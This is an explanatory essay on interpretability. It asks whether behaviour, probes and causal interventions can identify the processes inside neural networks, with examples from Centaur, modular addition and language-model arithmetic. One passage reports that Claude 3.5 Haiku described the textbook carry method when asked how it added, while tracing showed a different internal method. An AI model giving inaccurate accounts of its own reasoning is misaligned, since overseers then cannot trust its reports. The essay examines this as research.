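The magic carpet experiment comes closest to testing whether Centaur follows a rule, because the task stays the same and only the story changes. The reasoning result is less impressive. Its questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five answers. If the experiment kept all five, giving each a 20% chance would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. Centaur's advantage over Llama might then mean only that it was less confident in wrong answers.

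Eight of Oh and Gobet's fourteen models, trained in much the same way as Centaur, had nearly the same scores on Psych-101 (0.51 to 0.54) but widely different scores on new experiments (0.79 to 1.03).

### Removing or replacing the instructions

People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can often predict the next one without any information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could outperform cognitive models even with no task in the prompt, and that, without the earlier choices, it did worse than those models in other tasks.

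Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. One version removed the instructions but kept the description of each round, such as which tree the participant saw and how many points they received. Another kept only the sequence of key presses. The third replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, whatever else the prompt contained.

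Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced with misleading ones. When given only the key presses, it did so on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The misleading instructions are weak evidence for this. The prompt still listed the participant's real choices, and someone who pressed J in 12 of 30 rounds had clearly not been told to press it every time. Centaur is meant to predict that person's next choice, so a model that understood the instructions perfectly should also disregard them. The results from prompts without instructions are ambiguous too, because the descriptions of the rounds reveal much of the task. The result with key presses alone is the hardest to reconcile with a model that depends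 on understanding the task.

Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original prompts than with any of the altered ones. Liu and Ding accept that Centaur is sensitive to context, but suggest that the original prompts may have helped because they resembled its training data. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, said that the study doesn't refute the broader programme but does "shift the burden of proof". Live Science asked Centaur's developers to comment on the criticism but had not heard back by publication.

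### Which information do the predictions depend on?

Oh and Gobet ran more detailed tests on the same eight of their own models, not on Centaur itself. They removed information in stages across 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's predictive success remained:

retention = (ln k − score with altered prompt) / (ln k − score with original prompt)

Here k is the number of possible answers and ln k is the score for guessing at random. With two answers, ln k is 0.69. If a model scores 0.49 on the original prompt and 0.52 on the altered one, it retains 0.17 / 0.20 = 85% of its improvement over random guessing.

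| Prompt | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Original | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Same layout, but vague phrases such as "some points" in place of what people saw and the results they got | −12% |
| Earlier choices only, with a minimal list of options | −26% |

Removing the instructions reduced predictive accuracy only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found, but hiding everything participants saw and were told eliminated almost all of it. Earlier choices alone were enough for good predictions in some experiments, including the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average. This is good evidence against the claim that such models rely only on choice history.

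The size of the loss is harder to interpret. A model could retain 0% by predicting equal probabilities when it lacked information, so a negative value means that the altered prompts led the models into confident mistakes. This is probably in part because the models had never encountered prompts with such vague descriptions. Training a new model on choice history alone would give a fairer estimate of how much information that history contains.

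In another test, Oh and Gobet changed only the order of past rounds. In one experiment, participants picked the odd one out of three objects. Each trio was independent of the others, so the order should not matter, and shuffling it hardly changed the models' predictions. In the other experiment, people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Shuffling did change the predictions there, as it should, because each offer depended on the previous answer. One would expect these results if the models had learned how the two experiments work, but a model that ignored the earlier trios would also pass the odd-one-out test.

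### Is Centaur a model without a theory?

Better predictions would not answer some objections to Centaur. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) argues that the model has not been severely tested on the effects that matter most to psychological theory, and that it lacks basic limits of the human mind, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experiment is changed in simple ways. The paper adds that even if Centaur did behave like a person, it would be unclear what we had learned about how people think.

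*Not Even Wrong* (2025) takes this last point further and describes Centaur as heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that the same method could probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them. This applies the earlier concern about restrictiveness to a training method instead of a theory.

Binz and colleagues report that Centaur fails to predict non-human behaviour. In an experiment where participants guessed the moves of either people or an artificial agent, Centaur predicted people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the agent's 35% of the time, similar to the human participants' results. But Centaur had already been trained on human choices, so this doesn't show what the same method would learn from the agent's choices.

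The researchers present Centaur as a first step towards a unified theory and as a guide for developing theories. Helmholtz Munich, where the lead researchers work, goes further in *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, which describes Centaur as combining a transparent explanation with reliable prediction. The tests of prediction don't support the claim of transparency.

The strongest behavioural evidence in the Centaur paper comes from three tasks in which the model generated whole sequences of choices, with its own earlier answers in the prompt instead of a participant's. Namazova and colleagues (2025) still considered its ability to generate behaviour largely untested, and examined it in three tasks of their own.

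In one of the tasks in the Centaur paper, participants choose one of two spaceships and look for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each ship usually goes to a particular planet but sometimes ends up at the other. Suppose a participant finds treasure after a ship lands on the planet it rarely visits. Someone who repeats what worked will take the same ship again, while someone who plans ahead will take the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. Some people mainly do one or the other, some mix the two, and Centaur's simulated choices showed a similar spread.

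*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning of this kind. That is true of its design, but the other transformer learned enough about the Othello board to help with new tasks even though nobody built a map of the board into it. Centaur may have learned to work out where each ship usually goes, or it may have learned which choices tend to follow a rare trip with treasure. The simulated choices would look the same in either case.

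## Can behaviour alone settle which internal process produced it?

Centaur's choices in the spaceship task fit at least two internal processes. More tasks might rule one out, but there is a general argument that behaviour can never settle such a question, because for any internal process some other process gives the same outputs. Mathematicians proved a version of this for simple machines, and psychologists later made a similar argument about theories of the mind.

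### Two machines that no experiment can tell apart

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. An experimenter gives such a machine a series of inputs, records the outputs, and tries to work out what happens inside.

Suppose a sealed box has a button and a lamp, and each press switches the lamp on or off. The box could contain either of these machines:

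| Presses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| State of machine A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State of machine B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Machine A alternates between two states. Machine B cycles through four states and lights the lamp in states 1 and 3. The lamp behaves the same way in both machines for every series of presses, but after two presses A is back in its starting state and B is not. Someone who has only the button and the lamp cannot find out whether the box's internal state after two presses differs from its starting state.

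*Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) defines two relations between machines. Two machines have the same behaviour if each state of one has a counterpart in the other that gives the same outputs for every series of inputs. For their internal machinery to match, the counterparts must also stay paired after every step. Machine B's machinery can't match A's, because A returns to its starting state after two presses and no state of B returns to itself after two presses.

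They also prove that every machine has a smallest behavioural equivalent, which is unique apart from the names of its states. For the box, this is machine A. Behaviour therefore determines the smallest machine that could be inside, but concluding that the box really contains it requires assuming that the box has no superfluous parts. That assumption is hard to defend for a trained network with many spare units.

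Moore also showed that no finite experiment can distinguish a machine from every possible alternative. For example, a machine that behaves like A for 1,000 presses and then leaves the lamp on forever can't be distinguished from A by any test of 1,000 presses or fewer. A long enough experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows the maximum number of states, the machine can get from any state to any other, and no two states always lead to the same outputs. Machine B fails the last condition because its states 0 and 2 always lead to the same outputs.

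### Pictures or descriptions

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people think with mental pictures or with something like written descriptions. Shepard and Metzler had shown people drawings of two objects at different angles and asked whether the objects had the same shape. When the shapes matched, people took about a second longer for every 60 degrees of difference in angle, as if they were rotating a picture in their heads at a steady speed.

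John Anderson argued in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that such results can't decide the question. Suppose the picture theory says that people hold a picture I and apply a process T to it, which produces the rotated picture T(I). Let f translate each picture into a description, with a different description for every picture. A rival theory can then say that people hold f(I) and apply the process

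T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

which turns the description back into a picture, rotates it and describes the result. The outcome is f(T(I)), the description of exactly what the picture theory predicts, so both theories predict the same answers.

This rival arguably contains the picture theory, but another could work without pictures by storing the object's angle as a number and reducing it one degree at a time, with each step taking a sixtieth of a second. A difference of 60 degrees would then take one second, just as in the picture theory. Anderson concluded that behaviour couldn't settle the dispute, although physiological evidence might, and that researchers could still prefer a theory for its simplicity or efficiency.

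Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of the picture theory, thought behaviour could reveal more about the internal process. He distinguished weak equivalence, in which two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, from strong equivalence, in which they also go through the same steps using the same basic operations. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), he treated response times as evidence about strong equivalence, provided that researchers first establish which operations are basic. That has not been established for the one-degree steps above. They were chosen to fit the data, and a system that stores an angle as a number could just as well change it in one jump.

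### When is "as if" enough?

Many economists would reply that the internal process doesn't matter. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman defended theories whose assumptions plainly misdescribe the process. In his examples, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of colliding balls, and the leaves on a tree grow as if each were seeking as much sunlight as possible. Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, so it doesn't matter that billiard players don't solve equations.

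This defence works for two of the conclusions researchers draw from a comparison. To predict how many people will take a sure 40 over an even chance of 100, researchers only need people to choose as if they maximised expected utility. The same condition is enough for a network if they want a short summary of its outputs over a range of gambles.

The defence doesn't help with the third conclusion, about the network's internal reasons, because a network can behave as if it compared utilities without representing any. The defence is also weaker outside the conditions where researchers have tested the theory. If the balls were much heavier, a billiard player who calculates shots would need only the new weight, but one who learned by practice would have to practise more.

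### Two ways to add on a clock

The problem matters more because networks trained on the same task can learn different processes, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. With a limit of 12, 10 + 3 = 1. The networks were trained with a limit of 59 and reached perfect accuracy.

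Earlier researchers had described a procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It places the numbers around a circle, 30 degrees apart when the limit is 12, and represents each by its coordinates (cos, sin). The number 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.50, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). The Clock then adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.87

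sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.50

The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30 degrees, which is the position of 1.

The other procedure, the Pizza, starts with the same circle but averages the two points. For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees. The numbers 5 and 8 also add to 1, and their average, (−0.68, −0.18), lies on the same line through the centre, on the other side. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the average is on. It can do this without multiplication because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to compute in a network built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero.

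Both procedures give every possible answer a score, and the network picks the highest. With a and b as angles, the Clock's score for the correct answer is always 1, and the Pizza's is |cos((a − b)/2)|. These are the scores for four pairs that add up to 8:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. Every line passes through the centre, so a Pizza with one circle can't answer this question. The trained networks avoided this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another.

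Zhong and colleagues compared two networks, one with fixed attention and one with learned attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer weighs the parts of its input. When they restricted the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%. They also measured how much each network's scores for correct answers depended on the difference between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The result was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the learned-attention network. They concluded that the fixed-attention network used the Pizza and the learned-attention network used the Clock.

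These networks are less alike than Moore's machines, because researchers can tell them apart by recording all 59 scores instead of only their answers. Whether two systems are behaviourally equivalent therefore depends on how much of the output researchers record, and a comparison based on which gamble most people chose uses very little of it.

### Did the networks really differ?

Later researchers have questioned whether the two networks used different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of a single, more abstract procedure, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. That theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.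 Each group of neurons in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, though less sharply, and the groups together pick out one.

A second paper by some of the same researchers, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), covers 703 trained networks and two of the models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed a filled disc, as they did in the Pizza network. Adding two points on a circle produces this shape. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

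Their statistical comparison of the 703 networks covers only networks with one hidden layer and assumes that each neuron responds to the sum of two waves, one for each number. A shared first step also doesn't explain why the two original networks distributed their scores so differently. Zhong and colleagues found many networks that fit neither description. By their strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles.

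So the example is weaker evidence than it first seemed that training produces different algorithms behind the same answers. It also shows that "the same process" has more than one meaning, since two networks may share an abstract procedure but carry it out differently, as Marr's levels allow. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found such a difference when they used various learning methods to train networks on addition with a limit of 31. Every method that led networks to generalise after first memorising the examples produced the same wave-based algorithm. But the standard method spread the work over the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer, while a modified version spread it over 254. The two networks answered 99.8% and 97.6% of new questions correctly.

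### What can behaviour rule out?

Behaviour can rule out a process even if it can't identify the one a network uses. If a network correctly adds 1 and 7 modulo 12, it isn't using the Pizza algorithm with a single circle. In the lottery example with all the amounts multiplied by ten, an output of 8% would rule out the claim that the network averages similar problems, as long as its training included no larger stakes.

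*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes one researcher's finding that GPT-3, an early language model, did about as well as nine-year-old children on questions about what a person with a mistaken belief will do. Another researcher then made small changes to the questions that didn't alter the required inference, and performance fell sharply. This is good evidence that the original answers didn't come from a general ability to reason about beliefs.

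Good performance on the altered questions would not have established that a language model understands other minds. Psychologists trust such tests with children because they have other evidence about how children come to have this ability, and they have no comparable evidence for a language model. Millière and Buckner add that a failure may not show that the ability is missing. A person who understands a sentence may still misread it because of limited memory or attention, and something similar may be true of language models.

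So researchers can refute a proposed process only if it is specified in enough detail to predict particular outputs, including the effects of noise and memory. Theories of choice are rarely that specific. Expected utility theory predicts which gamble people prefer, and researchers add a noise term whose size they estimate from the same data. If a prediction fails, they can blame the noise, the form of the utility function or a limit on attention, and keep the claim that something inside the system compares utilities. Ruling out one process doesn't establish its rival, since a process that nobody has considered may predict the same 8%.

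### Which features does the output depend on?

Researchers can also find out what a network responds to. Suppose a network identifies birds in photographs and tends to answer "oriole" when the breast is orange. It may be responding to the colour, or to the leafy backgrounds that happen to appear in photographs of orioles. Recolouring the breast without changing the background would help show which it is.

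Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, try to answer such questions without altering any images. They start with photographs in which people have labelled readable features, such as wing colour and beak shape. An algorithm then tests which features are associated with the network's output among images that are alike in other respects. If breast colour and the output are unrelated among images with the same background, the algorithm removes the link between them. The pattern of remaining associations may be enough to infer that a feature causes the output, or that both have a common cause nobody labelled, but it may also leave the question unsettled.

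This requires a lot of data and a well-chosen list of features, none of which completely determines another. It also requires that causal influences never cancel out exactly, because a feature that raised the output by one route and lowered it equally by another would look irrelevant. Sani and colleagues describe the result as an "intentionally coarse approximation" of how the network predicts.

Knowing exactly which input features affect a network's output does not settle which process produced it. In modular addition, the answer depends on both numbers, and raising either by one raises the answer by one, whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Likewise, both imaginary lottery networks depend on the prizes and the probabilities. An ordinary comparison with a theory may not even identify the features that matter. If larger prizes usually come with lower probabilities in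 the dataset, a network that responds only to the probabilities can appear to respond to both.

### Times, errors and learning speed

Behaviour includes how long a system takes to answer, as well as the answer itself. Suppose two machines find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. One adds them one by one, and the other calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both return 5,050 when n is 100. When n rises to 1,000, the first machine needs about ten times as many steps, while the second still needs only one addition, one multiplication and one division. If every step takes about the same time, we can tell the machines apart by timing them.

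The argument depends on that condition about time. A machine that used the formula and then waited before answering could imitate the slower one, as in Anderson's example. Researchers can make such an added delay a less plausible explanation by measuring how long each operation takes in one task and using those times to predict response times in another. Few theories of choice specify how long their operations take.

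Response times are uninformative for many networks, because an ordinary feed-forward network performs the same number of operations on every input, however difficult the problem is for people. A language model that reasons in writing produces longer text for some problems, but its length needn't match the number of steps in the process a theory describes.

Errors may be more informative. If a small random amount were added to each score, a one-circle Pizza would first go wrong on nearly opposite pairs, while a Clock would go wrong equally often on all pairs. This assumes the noise affects all scores alike. With several circles, the errors would be harder to recognise because each circle has its own difficult pairs.

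Learning speed can mislead researchers about which algorithm a network uses. Sager and colleagues retrained their two addition networks on subtraction. Both had used the same algorithm for addition, but the one that concentrated its work in fewer neurons learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely because it had more spare neurons to use. Without access to the neurons, researchers could easily have attributed the difference in speed to a difference in algorithm.

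### Recovering a network from its outputs

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) is the most direct challenge to the general argument. It proves that, for many ReLU networks, someone who can choose any inputs and observe the exact outputs can work out the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the weights.

The method works because a ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces. For example, a network with one input x, one hidden neuron and the output 2 × ReLU(x − 3) returns 0, 0, 2 and 4 for inputs of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The slope changes at 3, where the neuron switches on, and the size of the change equals the product of the neuron's input and output weights.

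With two inputs, the points where a neuron switches on or off form a line. The lines for first-layer neurons are straight, so counting the straight lines gives the number of neurons in that layer. The equation of each line gives that neuron's incoming weights up to a scale and a sign. The line for a second-layer neuron bends where it crosses a first-layer line, because one of the second-layer neuron's inputs switches there. The amount of bending determines the weight between the two neurons and the missing signs. The same steps work for each deeper layer.

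Some ambiguity always remains. Doubling the weights before a neuron and halving those after it does not change the outputs, so the network above gives the same outputs as ReLU(2x − 6). Reordering the neurons in a layer has no effect on the outputs either. These differences hardly matter for the internal process, but in some networks more is left undetermined. If one neuron is never active at the same time as another that feeds it, a small change in the weight between them does not affect any output, so no query can reveal that weight.

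In experiments, the method recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and nearly all of the second layer of two-layer networks. The networks were small, with only ten neurons in most layers. The method assumes a fully connected network with units like ReLUs, and Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that it fails if the outputs are noisy.

This doesn't contradict Moore, because Rolnick and Körding exclude networks whose internal differences never affect the output. For the remaining networks, the complete set of exact outputs determines the weights. But a comparison with a theory uses nothing close to a complete set. For example, nobody picked the problems in choices13k to find the points where a network's neurons switch. People's choices are also far too noisy for the method, as are the answers of a language model that returns a randomly sampled word.

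A closer match to the theory would not solve this. The utility function 0.57√x is a smooth curve, whereas a ReLU network's output, before any final conversion into probabilities, is made of straight pieces. Such a network can only approximate the curve, and many networks with different weights would do so equally well. Even if the match were within a tenth of a percentage point on every gamble, researchers could not tell from it which of these networks they had.

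Having the network's weights would not settle the question either. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had every weight of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had studied, and the two groups still disagreed about which algorithm those networks use.

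## What does evidence from inside the network add?

Researchers can record and change every number inside a neural network, but the numbers are unlabeled. Looking inside is therefore more useful when they have a specific claim to test. If a network's outputs match expected-utility theory, the claim might be that the network calculates a value for each gamble and that these values determine its output. To test this, researchers need a criterion for when the values count as the network's reason for its output.

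### Having a reason and acting on it

The philosopher Donald Davidson considered this question for people in his 1963 essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*. He pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a woman takes a sure 40 over an even chance of 100. She dislikes risk, which is a reason to take the 40. But this time she misread the prize as 10, and she would have taken the 40 even if she loved risk. Her dislike of risk fits the choice but didn't cause it. Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action.

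Causing the action may not be enough either. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and is so unnerved by this wish that he loses his grip. The wish caused him to let go, but he didn't let go for that reason. Networks raise a similar problem. Damaging almost any internal state will change the output somehow, so the change has to be the one the theory predicts.

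Davidson wrote about people with beliefs and desires, but the distinction also applies to a network that has neither. For a network, it suggests three tests of a theory's variable:

1. Researchers can read the variable's value from the network's internal states.
2. When they change the state that holds it, the output changes as the theory predicts.
3. Both results hold on new inputs, which the researchers didn't use to find the state.

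*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives similar conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about it, and the network must use that information. They add that the state must be able to be wrong. Suppose a network answers 7 when asked for 1 + 2 + 3, and the state that normally holds the sum of the first two numbers holds 4. The theory that the network starts by adding those two numbers would then explain the mistake as well as the correct answers.

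### Reading a variable with a probe

To find out whether a layer contains a variable, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts the variable from the layer's activity. They run the network on many inputs, record the activity, fit the probe to some of the recordings and test it on the rest. The orbit researchers used such a probe to look for force.

An accurate probe shows that a layer contains the information, but the probe may have done the calculation itself. If a layer stores x and y in separate units, a probe that takes weighted sums can recover x + y perfectly even if the network has not yet added them. Researchers often train a second probe on random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise, but that check would not show whether the probe did the addition.

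The network may also contain a variable and never use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a small network to illustrate this. It adds three numbers, x, y and z, and has three internal units:

| Unit | What it calculates | Value for (1, 2, 3) | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x + y | 3 | 0 |
| B | x + y + z | 6 | 1 |
| C | z | 3 | 0 |

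The network's output comes entirely from unit B, which adds all three numbers at once. A probe can also read x + y from unit A without error, which could wrongly suggest that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

### Copying a state from one run to another

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the variable. Suppose the theory is that a network adds x and y, stores the sum at some location L, and then adds z. The test has five steps:

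1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the state at L. If the theory is right, this state holds 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the state at L with the recorded one before the network continues.
4. Make the same replacement in the theory. The stored sum is now 9 and z is still 3, so the theory predicts 12.
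5. Compare the network's new output with 12.

In the three-unit network, copying the state of unit A leaves the output at 6, so the theory fails. If the outputs match for every pair of inputs, and the state that holds z passes the same test, then the theory is a causal abstraction of the network. A causal abstraction leaves out detail but correctly predicts what happens when researchers change the states that correspond to its variables. Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million pairs to check.

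Geiger and colleagues use the pair (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) to explain the method, but this pair can't show which two numbers the network adds first. The source numbers are each 3 higher than the base numbers, so replacing any two of them raises the output by 6. A different source input separates the possibilities:

| What the state at L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (5, 3, 5) |
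|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 11 |
| x + z | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing that the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares theories of this kind in GPT-2 small, an early language model that the researchers trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. By a given layer, the model may have added one of the three pairs, all three numbers, or nothing yet.

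The last possibility is important to include because, if a layer still stores x, y and z separately, researchers can change x and y together so that their sum equals the source's sum. The output will then match the prediction of the theory that the network adds x and y first, and the same method works for the other two pairs. Researchers can recognise such a layer because they can also copy x on its own, which would be impossible if the layer had kept only the sum.

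Researchers usually test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the share of interventions on which the network and the theory give the same output. A high score can be misleading if many of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged. If half the swaps on a yes-or-no task are like this, a state that the network never uses scores 50%. A high score on well-chosen pairs still applies only to those pairs, and *PLOT* (2026) cautions that it doesn't establish that the theory is an exact abstraction of the network.

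### Trying it on a language model

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their theory came from logic. It starts with the relations between matching phrases in the two sentences and combines them step by step into a relation between the whole sentences. BERT answered 88% of a difficult set of test questions correctly.

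Probes found the relation between the sentences' object phrases (such as "odd idea" and "idea") in nearly every location the researchers examined, but swapping states had the predicted effect in only a few. In most locations, therefore, BERT didn't use this information in the way the theory describes.

The theory also worked only for some inputs. The researchers took 1,000 examples that BERT had answered correctly, tried the swap on every pair, and looked for the largest group in which every swap worked. They found sizeable groups for almost all of the theory's variables. But they chose each group by its results, so they would still have to show they can tell in advance which new examples the theory covers.

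A network may also spread a variable over several units. Suppose one unit holds (x + y) + z and another holds (x + y) − z. For the input (1, 2, 3), these units hold 6 and 0, and half their total is x + y. To change x + y from 3 to 9 while leaving z alone, researchers have to set the two units to 12 and 6. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a distributed interchange intervention for such cases, in which researchers convert the units into new coordinates, swap a value there, and convert back.

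Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network for which this was necessary. It received two pairs of objects and answered yes if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. Researchers expected it to compare the objects within each pair first, but they couldn't find groups of neurons that held these two comparisons. They found the comparisons after they rotated the coordinates of a layer.

### How do language models add?

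Addition is a good subject for these methods because the textbook process is well known. To add 36 and 59, you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5, carry 1, and add 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. If a language model answers 95, its answer matches the result of this process, as does every other correct sum it gives.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers this question. They built a version of the model with some parts replaced by units that are easier to interpret, and traced how these units influence one another. They found parallel pathways, including one that estimates the answer at about 92 and one that uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5. If the estimate is off by less than 5, the answer must be 95, the only number from 88 to 96 that ends in 5. The researchers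 also suppressed groups of these units in the original model to check that the pathways affected the answer.

When they asked the model how it had got 95, it gave the textbook explanation, including the carried 1. The model had learned from many texts that explain addition this way, and it can reproduce the explanation without having used that method. A model's description of its own method is another output, so researchers have to test it like any other theory. If a model writes out its working before it answers, however, it can use what it has written. Researchers can test whether it does by changing a written step and checking whether the answer changes.

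In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. The textbook explanation is behaviourally faithful wherever the model adds correctly.

Suppose researchers could copy the model's state for the last digits from 31 + 52, where 1 + 2 = 3, into its run for 36 + 59. The output could show which process the model follows. In the textbook process, the answer ends in 3 and there is nothing to carry, so the model should output 83. If a separate pathway estimates the size, the estimate is still about 92, and combining it with a last digit of 3 should give 93.

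In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied several open models and also found no textbook procedure. They traced most of the models' arithmetic to a small share of neurons, many of which respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or a number that leaves a certain remainder when divided. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its pattern a little more likely, and together they single out the right one. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics. When they switched off the neurons whose patterns fitted a question, the models got that question wrong much more often.

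These studies give good evidence against the textbook process in the models they examined, all from 2024 or earlier, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same open models and concluded that the models use a version of the Clock algorithm from modular addition. The two accounts might describe the same calculation in different terms, since a neuron that responds to remainders could also be part of a Clock algorithm.

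### Several explanations can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how often different explanations of one network pass the same tests. They trained a network on the logical function XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. A network could calculate this in several ways. It could work out "a or b" and "a and b", and output 1 when only the first is true. It could also work out "a without b" and "b without a", and output 1 when either is true.

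The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could check every possibility. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that run from input to output, and found 85 that calculated XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways. They then used interchange interventions to test two algorithms. Both passed, and the researchers found 159 ways of matching the algorithms' variables to neurons that gave a perfect score.

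Some of these numbers are less worrying than they look. A circuit that can do the task alone may not be the part the whole network relies on. The 159 matches involve just two algorithms, so most must differ only in which neurons they assign to a variable. XOR is also an easy test because, apart from small random variations, it has only four inputs and so 16 pairs to swap between, compared with a million for three digits. But both algorithms passed, which is still a problem because they contain different variables and so imply different reasons for the output.

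As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfectly matching explanations rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logical functions at once lowered the number, which suggests that some of the ambiguity comes from spare neurons. Language models do many tasks but also have far more neurons, so it is hard to say how these results apply to them. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not arise in large models, but think that anyone who believes this should explain why.

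Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on its purpose. Engineers who want to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. The claim that a network bases its output on a particular variable is more demanding. It fails if a theory without that variable passes the same tests equally well, but it can survive if the variable turns up in two places, since the network may hold two copies. Two papers suggest that ambiguity about location is normal. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a theory and a network under every corresponding intervention doesn't show where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that there can be several valid ways to map a given network onto a given theory.

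### When the conversion does the work

Distributed interventions create another difficulty because researchers choose how to convert the units into new coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any reversible conversion is allowed, almost any algorithm that solves a task will pass the test on almost any network that solves it.

If a layer still contains all the information in the input, however scrambled, a complicated enough conversion can compute x + y from it. After the swap, the conversion back can produce whatever state makes the remaining layers output the number the theory predicts. In that case the conversion has done the addition, so the test provides no evidence about how the network adds.

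The proof assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output, and that the network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can. These conditions are plausible but not certain for many language models.

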